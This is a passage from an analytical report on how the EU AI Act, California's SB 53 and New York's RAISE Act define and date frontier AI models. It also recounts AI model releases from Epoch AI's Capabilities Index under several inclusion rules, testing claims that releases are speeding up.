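That total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data for training. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to include the computation for all 100. It can leave out evaluations and failed experiments. If it passes a larger model's abilities on to a smaller one, a technique called *distillation*, it can also leave the larger model's training out of the smaller model's total. A small model distilled from a leading one could therefore score highly and still have a fairly low total.

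### Placing a model on the EU market

In the AI Act, the event closest to a release is *placing on the market*. This is the first time a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's examples include supplying the model through an API, a download, a cloud service, a web chatbot or a mobile app. An announcement alone is not enough. The date is when the model first becomes available in any of these ways, so publishing the weights later doesn't change it.

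Limited access can also count, since the Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once its developer has made it available to another company there, for example to build into a product. A model used only inside its developer can qualify too, if the internal processes it is used for are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. Outsiders would rarely be able to tell when such a model first qualified.

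The legal date under the Act is also specific to the EU. If a company launches a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May, the legal date is in May. Release datasets usually give one date for the whole world.

### When a new version is a new model

The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. *Pre-training* is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. Later training by the same company doesn't create a new model, even if scores improve a lot or the company gives the result a new name. If OpenAI built all five versions of GPT-4o from one pre-training run, they are one model under this rule. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are also one model under the rule, and Epoch AI merged them too in its 2025 forecast.

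This rule prevents companies from affecting the count by how they name their models. But a list-keeper would have to know which products share a pre-training run, and that is harder to find out than a version number.

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if

computation for the modification > ⅓ × training computation of the original model.

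For an original model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

If the modifying company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A modification of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore create a new model, but it would fall well short of the cutoff if the company knew that the original had used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The number of legally separate models can depend on what the original developer discloses.

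A company's deadline depends on when its model reached the market and on the version rule. Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025 for new models, but have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The longer deadline also covers later versions of those models by the same company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff. The longer deadline applies if Anthropic built Opus 4.1 from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which came out that May. Otherwise, Anthropic had to comply for Opus 4.1 at once.

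This difference became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A foundation model is broadly similar to what the EU calls a general-purpose model. By the estimates Kumar and Manning used, only two publicly available models had passed California's threshold by April 2025.

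California's total includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material modifications. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, releases it, and then uses another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The first version is below the threshold, but the updated version, at 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, is a frontier model. A dataset based on this definition would date the model's entry from the release of the update.

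In California, a *frontier developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so early testing by a safety institute would not set the deployment date.

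The report must give the model's release date, but the law doesn't define "release date". It also sets no measure of substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide which changes are substantial. Two companies could therefore treat similar point releases differently and both comply with the law.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

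The original RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a computing cost above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also replaced a computation test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York too will require developers to state a release date, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relies on law firms' summaries.

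| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, open to challenge | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as California |
| Updates by the same developer | Same model if from the same pre-training run | New report if substantially modified | – |
| Strictest duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold |
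| Timing | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Approved September 2025 | Applies from January 2027 |

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Kumar and Manning's forecast, made before the Commission published its guidelines, shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold could grow.

They first projected the total computation used for AI. One source implied growth of 3.4 times a year, and the history of training runs implied 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a median of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 percent of the computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

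Kumar and Manning then divided this training computation among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of each year's training computation, and models in the next size band used about 9 percent. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and that the largest model would usually use between 5 and 50 percent of each year's total. They filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its share of the computation was used up, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

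| Year | Total above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by year's end | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two forecasts are running totals, while the last gives new models for each year.

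Simple arithmetic explains why the yearly number near the frontier hardly changes. Let *T* be the year's total training computation, *s* the largest model's share of it, and *a* the average size of the models near the frontier, as a fraction of the largest. Then

number near the frontier ≈ 0.9 × *T* / (*a* × *s* × *T*) = 0.9 / (*a* × *s*).

The total, *T*, cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how much computation the industry uses. It is about 14 if the largest model takes 16 percent of the computation and the average model near the frontier is 40 percent as large. With a fixed threshold, *T* doesn't cancel, and the number of models above the threshold grows with total computation. The count therefore stays steady largely because of the assumption that companies will keep dividing computation in the same way. It would rise if many companies trained models of nearly equal size, since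 each would have a smaller share.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the recorded counts fell within its 90% intervals. This is modest support, because they had based the method's settings on data that included those years. They also expected their medians to be somewhat low, because their main source, Epoch AI's list of notable models, is incomplete.

The totals are also not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Some models will never reach the EU market. Others may be image or video generators, whose status was unclear when Kumar and Manning wrote. Companies that modify existing models could increase the number, while the Commission's later decision to count everything from one pre-training run as a single model reduces it.

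A moving threshold would give regulators a more stable workload, but companies would find it harder to plan. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could reset the threshold every three months to cover new models within a factor of ten of the size of the largest model existing at the start of that period. A company planning a longer training run might not know which threshold would apply when it finished. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider this kind of predictability, among other things, when it does.

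The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold also depends on the source of the danger. A fixed threshold is better if a certain amount of training lets a model help make a biological weapon, because the model can still do so after larger models appear. If the main concern is new abilities that nobody has studied, a moving threshold makes more sense. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

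The EU and California both set numerical thresholds that can be revised. The Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold without a new act of parliament, while California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Each revision would create a break in a dataset's series unless its maintainers also applied the old threshold to new models.

### The definitions applied to three models

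GPT-5.6 Sol, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Kimi K3.1 Pro show how these rules would work in a dataset. The dates below apply only if each model passes the relevant threshold, the law covers its developer, and access began in the EU and California on the same day as elsewhere.

| Model | Date under the EU's rule | Date under California's rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June or 9 July 2026, or the date of an earlier model | 26 June or 9 July 2026 |
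| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August version | 24 April 2026 if it continues the preview, otherwise 13 August | 13 August 2026 if substantially modified, otherwise no new event |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, or 16 July if it continues Kimi K3 | 23 October 2026 |

Under California law, deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol began on 26 June if the partners in its June preview were using the model in their own work, or on 9 July if they were mainly evaluating it. In the EU, the date would be 26 June if OpenAI supplied the model to a partner there for commercial use. But Sol wouldn't count as a new model in the EU if OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as an earlier GPT-5 model.

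The Commission says distillation is one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If OpenAI distilled the smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, from Sol, the guidelines don't make clear whether the EU should count one model or three.

California's rule could cover the August refresh of V4-Pro, because the duty to publish doesn't depend on a new name. A dataset using the EU's rule wouldn't give the refresh a separate row if it came from the same pre-training run as the preview.

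Kimi K3.1 Pro has a clearer date, since Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, too late to affect either result. That date could still matter in the EU, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they have no systemic risk. Moonshot AI couldn't have qualified for that exemption before it published the weights.

The assumption about thresholds is harder to check, because outsiders have to estimate a closed model's training computation. Suppose the estimate for Sol is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and is accurate to within a factor of 3, Epoch AI's highest confidence grade. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but nobody outside the company could tell whether Sol was a frontier model in California. Even for models with published parameters and training data, the estimate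 has to include later training.

### Why regulators still use computation

Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler's argument that a threshold is a first filter, which picks out models for closer examination. Defenders of these thresholds don't claim that training computation measures danger precisely, but it is useful as a filter because it tends to rise with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy, but considers it the most suitable one at present for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A company can also estimate training computation before training begins, when there are no benchmark scores yet.

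Developers know roughly how much computation they use, and in the EU they must report it to the Commission when a model passes the threshold. The Commission may therefore have figures that are missing from public datasets because developers keep them secret. It can also demand information and examine the model itself.

This works only if regulators can check what companies tell them. In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

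## One table counted under different rules

Applying several inclusion rules to one table shows how much the rule itself matters. Comparing two lists of releases can't show this, because they usually also differ in their sources, dates and coverage. Epoch AI made the table used here from its Capabilities Index (ECI) data of 1 September 2026. The counts cover the 245 days from 7 October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro set a record, to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set one.

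### How to repeat the count

1. Keep the rows with a release date from 7 October 2025 to 9 June 2026, including both days. There are 49.
2. Treat Google and Google DeepMind as one developer. Count all the models a developer released on the same day as one event, and give the event the highest of their scores. This leaves 45 events. Only OpenAI loses rows, on four days when it released two models.
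3. For each event, find the best score of any model released up to and including that day, and subtract the event's own score. The result is how many points the event was behind the best model.
4. Keep the events that pass the chosen rule, sort them by date, and count the days between each event and the next. Two developers' releases on the same day have a gap of zero.
5. Divide 245 by the number of gaps to get the average. This works for every rule below because they all include the first and last events.

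These are the 17 events that were at most 5 points behind:

| Date | Model | ECI | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | Record |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.11 | 4.18 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 0.66 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | Record |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 3.09 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | Record |
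| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 151.73 | 3.34 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | Record |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 154.98 | 1.24 |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.16 | 4.06 |
| 17 February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 152.09 | 4.13 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 1.61 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | Record |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.93 | 2.62 |
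| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | Record |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.73 | 3.98 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | Record |

The other 28 events were further behind:

| Developer | Release dates |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 and 25 February, 31 March, 14, 20 and 27 April, 19 May, 2 June |
| Google | 3 March, 2 April, 19 May |
| MiniMax | 12 February, 18 March, 1 June |
| Z.ai | 22 December, 11 February, 7 April |
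| DeepSeek | 1 December, 24 April |
| Moonshot AI | 27 January, 20 April |
| OpenAI | 17 March, 5 May |
| Anthropic | 15 October |
| Meta | 8 April |
| Mistral AI | 28 April |
| Nvidia | 4 June |
| xAI | 17 April |

### From one release every four months to one every six days

| Rule | Events | Average gap in days | Gaps of 7 days or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters with no decimal in the name | 3 | 122.5 | 0 of 2 |
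| All record-setters | 7 | 40.8 | 0 of 6 |
| At most 3 points behind | 11 | 24.5 | 3 of 10 |
| At most 5 points behind | 17 | 15.3 | 8 of 16 |
| Every listed release | 45 | 5.6 | 35 of 44 |

All five rows use the same dates for the same models. Counting only the models that set a record gives a new leading model about every six weeks, while counting every release gives a new model more than once a week.

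How close together releases appear also depends on the counting rule. The closest record-setters came out 23 days apart, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro. The full list has four pairs of developers that released models on the same day.

GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were the only record-setting models without a decimal point in their names, and GPT-5 Pro was a stronger variant of a model already on sale.

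### The cut-off's sharp edge

Claude Opus 4.5 misses the 3-point rule by 0.09 points. It came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro had raised the best score to 153.06, so it needed 150.06 and scored 149.97. The 90% interval for its score runs from 148.00 to 152.68, more than 50 times as wide as the shortfall, so the data can't establish whether the model meets the rule.

Including it would raise the 3-point count from 11 to 12 and reduce the average gap from 24.5 to 22.3 days. Four of the 11 gaps would then be a week or less, up from 3 of 10.

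Two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before the 245-day period and miss the 3-point rule by 0.07 points each. Only one of the company's 2025 releases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passes the rule, but four would pass with a cut-off of 3.1 points. A comparison of companies based on the 3-point rule could therefore suggest that Anthropic spent most of 2025 away from the frontier, because three of its models missed the cut-off by less than 0.1 points each.

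The count rises unevenly as the cut-off moves:

| Largest distance behind the best | Events | Average gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 35.0 |
| 2 points | 10 | 27.2 |
| 3 points | 11 | 24.5 |
| 4 points | 14 | 18.8 |
| 5 points | 17 | 15.3 |
| 6 points | 18 | 14.4 |

Six releases were between 3.09 and 4.18 points behind, so small changes to the cut-off matter most in that range.

Three points is a reasonable but somewhat arbitrary cut-off. For many of the leading models, a 90% interval extends about 2 to 3 points on either side of the score, so a model starts to look distinguishable from the leader when the gap is very roughly 3 points.

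Reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, so a 3-point gap equals about 11 weeks of progress. Epoch AI found at the index's launch that 5 points equaled about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a model 3 points behind the leader can handle tasks about two-thirds as long. Whether such a model counts as frontier depends on the purpose, because a customer might not notice a difference that might matter to someone tracking the most dangerous capabilities.

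Epoch AI calculated the margins around its trend lines from 500 resampled versions of the data. Applying the 3-point rule to each version would give a range for the number of events, which would show how uncertain the count is.

### Why a longer list has more close pairs

Part of the rise in close pairs is arithmetic. The 44 gaps in the full list add up to 245 days, so at most 30 of them can be eight days or longer, because 31 such gaps would take at least 248 days. At least 14 gaps must therefore be a week or less, however the companies schedule their releases.

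Random timing produces many more. Suppose releases occur independently at a constant average rate, with an average gap of *m* days. The chance of a release on any given day is then about 1/*m*, and the chance of seven days in a row without one is about (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>7</sup>. This is close to *e*<sup>−7/*m*</sup>, the exact result if releases can happen at any moment. So

expected share of gaps within a week = 1 − *e*<sup>−7/*m*</sup>.

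For the 3-point rule, *m* is 24.5 days, so the expected share is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.286</sup>, or 25 percent. The four main rules compare with chance as follows:

| Rule | Expected share within a week | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| All record-setters | 16% | 0% |
| At most 3 points behind | 25% | 30% |
| At most 5 points behind | 37% | 50% |
| Every listed release | 72% | 80% |

Random timing would produce most of the increase from 0 to 80 percent as the list gets longer. The formula ignores that the period starts and ends on a release, but this makes little difference. Holding those two dates fixed and scattering the other releases at random gives 14, 23, 35 and 71 percent.

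The observed shares are somewhat higher than expected under three of the rules, but differences of this size are common by chance. If each gap independently had the expected probability of being close (a week or less), there would be a 47 percent chance of at least three close gaps under the 3-point rule, a 20 percent chance of at least eight under the 5-point rule, and about a 16 percent chance of at least 35 in the full list. The record-setters would have a 36 percent chance of having none. These calculations are rough because the gaps have to fit into a fixed period, so they aren't fully independent. The three higher shares also aren't separate evidence, because each longer list includes all the events in the shorter ones.

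The shorter lists have so few gaps that only very strong bunching would be detectable. Of the six gaps between record-setters, at least four would have to be a week or less for the bunching to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. One disputed date can also change the result. Under the 3-point rule, the seven days between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro count as a close gap. Anthropic's model list dates Opus 4.7 to 14 April, which would widen that gap to nine days and lower the share of close gaps from 30 to 20 percent.

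Even a clear excess of close pairs wouldn't show that companies were reacting to one another, because companies that pause at the same time also tend to release models close together afterwards. Sam Altman told CNBC that the faster updates of early September 2026 were partly due to everyone returning from summer holidays, according to 凤凰网. The longest gap in the full list is 36 days, from 22 December to 27 January. If releases came at random, at a constant average rate of one every 5.6 days, only about one gap in 640 would be that long or longer. The winter holidays are an obvious explanation, though models missing from the list may have contributed.

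To show that one company responded to another, a researcher would need different evidence, such as internal plans, a launch moved at short notice, or one company consistently following the other over many releases. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, but a researcher can't tell from the dates alone whether either company changed its plans.

### Which rules show a speed-up

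5 February 2026 is the 121st day after the start of the period, almost exactly halfway. Splitting the events there gives:

| Rule | Up to 5 February | After 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| All record-setters | 4 | 3 |
| At most 3 points behind | 6 | 5 |
| At most 5 points behind | 9 | 8 |
| Every listed release | 13 | 32 |

Only the full list shows a speed-up, and it is large. But half of the 32 later events come from six developers that had none in the first part: Alibaba (eight), MiniMax (three), xAI (two), and Meta, Mistral AI and Nvidia (one each). The other six developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, rose from 13 events to 16.

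Alibaba's apparent jump from no releases to eight in four months probably overstates the speed-up, part of which may come from better coverage of recent models. The longer table behind Epoch AI's study of lead lengths lists qwen3-coder-next, evidently from Alibaba's Qwen line, with a date of 2 February 2026 but no score. The September table omits it.

The change in pace also accounts for some of the difference between the 80 percent of gaps in the full list that are close and the 72 percent expected from random timing. Allowing a different average gap before and after 5 February raises the expected share to 74 percent.

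### How the period and missing models affect the count

The period begins and ends with a record. This makes the averages easy to calculate, but it favours the record rule because it leaves out the long wait after Claude Fable 5. The table continues to mid-August, and the data are dated 1 September, 84 days after Claude Fable 5's release.

The full list has 16 more events in those 84 days, or about one every five days, so by that rule the summer looks as busy as the spring. It was much quieter by the other rules. No model set a new record, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were at most 3 points behind. Raising the limit to 5 points adds no others.

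Of the four July launches that Artificial Analysis described as frontier, only GPT-5.6 passes the 5-point rule on the ECI. Kimi K3 misses it by 0.15 points, and Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 are each more than 8 points behind.

"Every listed release" means every release with enough benchmark scores to enter the index, so models are missing throughout the period. Including OpenAI's unscored Codex models would add events on 12 November, 19 November and 18 December. The full list would then have 48 events, with an average gap of 5.2 days and 38 close gaps out of 47. All three fall before 5 February, so adding them would also weaken the apparent speed-up.

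Another omission is a flagship released in April. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that four Chinese companies released flagships between 20 and 24 April, but Epoch AI's table includes only those from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The fourth company may be Tencent, since Wikipedia's list dates the preview of its Hy3 model to 23 April.

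Missing scores, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, could affect the stricter rules too.

The scores are also retrospective. In the older data behind the lead-length study, Claude Fable 5 set no record, so the last one in the period would have been on 23 April. There would be six record-setters over 198 days, with an average gap of 39.6 days, close to the 40.8 days found with the September scores. Membership of the 3-point list changes more:

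| Model | Points behind, older data | Points behind, September data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.81 | 3.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.44 | 4.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.02 | 3.98 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes the 3-point rule with the older scores and fails it with the newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 misses it by 0.02 points with the older scores.

Scores continued to change after September. A chart by Globaia, based on the ECI, puts GPT-4 at 122 in November 2026, compared with 126 in the September table, and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. Anyone who repeats the count with current data should expect slightly different lists, even with the same rules and dates.

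### A published speed-up claim tested

Segreto's claim that releases are speeding up is among the easiest of its kind to check, because it comes with a method. Segreto counted models from the same family released on the same day as one launch. The average gap between the seven companies' flagships fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. If it kept shrinking at that rate, there would be a new flagship every day by 2029.

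The claim depends mainly on the word "flagship", which Segreto doesn't define by a score. The figures for Anthropic suggest that it covers at least one small model. Segreto reports average gaps of 116, 55 and 29 days between the company's releases in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's dates reproduce all three figures if Claude 3 is dated 4 March 2024 and its smallest version isn't counted separately. The 55-day average for 2025 requires six Anthropic releases, and Epoch AI's table has exactly six, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 7.3 points behind the best model when it came out.

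Segreto's rule therefore seems closer to counting every main language model from chosen companies than to counting only those at the frontier. This table compares it with three rules applied to Epoch AI's data:

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 16 July | 2026 as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto's flagships | 12 | 24 | 23 | 43 |
| Every listed release from the same seven companies | 26 | 41 | 26 | 48 |
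| At most 3 points behind, all companies | 13 | 14 | 8 | 15 |
| All record-setters | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Segreto's yearly release rate rises by about 80 percent from 2025 to 2026, while the rate for all listed releases from the same companies rises by 18 percent. One reason may be that Epoch AI lists previews and small models on separate days. Google alone has 12 release days in Epoch AI's table for 2025, half of Segreto's total for all seven companies.

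Under the two stricter rules, the pace barely changes over the whole period. A cut-off of 3.1 points would give 15, 17 and 8 events, so the near-misses don't affect that conclusion. The comparison with 2024 is less fair to Segreto, because the frontier advanced more slowly before reasoning models. Three points equalled about six months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, but only 11 weeks' worth at the later rate, so the rule became stricter in terms of time. This could hide a speed-up between 2024 and 2025, but not between 2025 and 2026.

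Segreto's count is therefore good evidence that the leading companies are releasing more products, but weak evidence that the best available model is changing more often. On the ECI, records set after September 2024 tend to be further apart in score than earlier ones, so progress can speed up even when the number of records stays steady.

Segreto acknowledges that much of the industry-wide trend is a *composition effect*, meaning that the average gap between releases falls when more companies are counted, even if none of them works faster. In 新智元's figures, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagships between them from the start of 2026 to 22 September, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese companies shortens the average gap to about six days.

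Looking at each company separately avoids this problem. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Mollick had suggested that even limited AI self-improvement should lead to faster releases, and that this speed-up was visible only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts counted major releases over a trailing four-quarter window and found that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled, to 6, and OpenAI's had more than doubled, to 5. Google had sped up only in the spring of 2026, and Meta and DeepSeek had not sped up.

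SwiftAlerts says it excluded point releases, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without point releases, the list would have very few entries for the year to June 2026. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 is OpenAI's only new whole-number flagship in those twelve months, and Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's only one by the date of the article. The reported speed-up therefore depends on point releases that the stated rule excludes.

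A stricter rule for a single company is to count only the days on which it beat its own previous best ECI score. Small models and most minor variants then drop out, whatever their names:

| Company | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 6 |

By this rule, Anthropic clearly sped up, while OpenAI's count changed by only one release. Anthropic's increase can't be a composition effect, since it involves only one company, and it doesn't come from adding small models. Dividing the same progress into smaller releases could also raise the count, but Anthropic's total gain between its first and last improvements of the year roughly doubled. Its best score rose from 134.29 to 143.02 in the earlier year and from 144.44 to 162.48 in the later one, while the average gain per step fell from about 4.4 points to 3.0.
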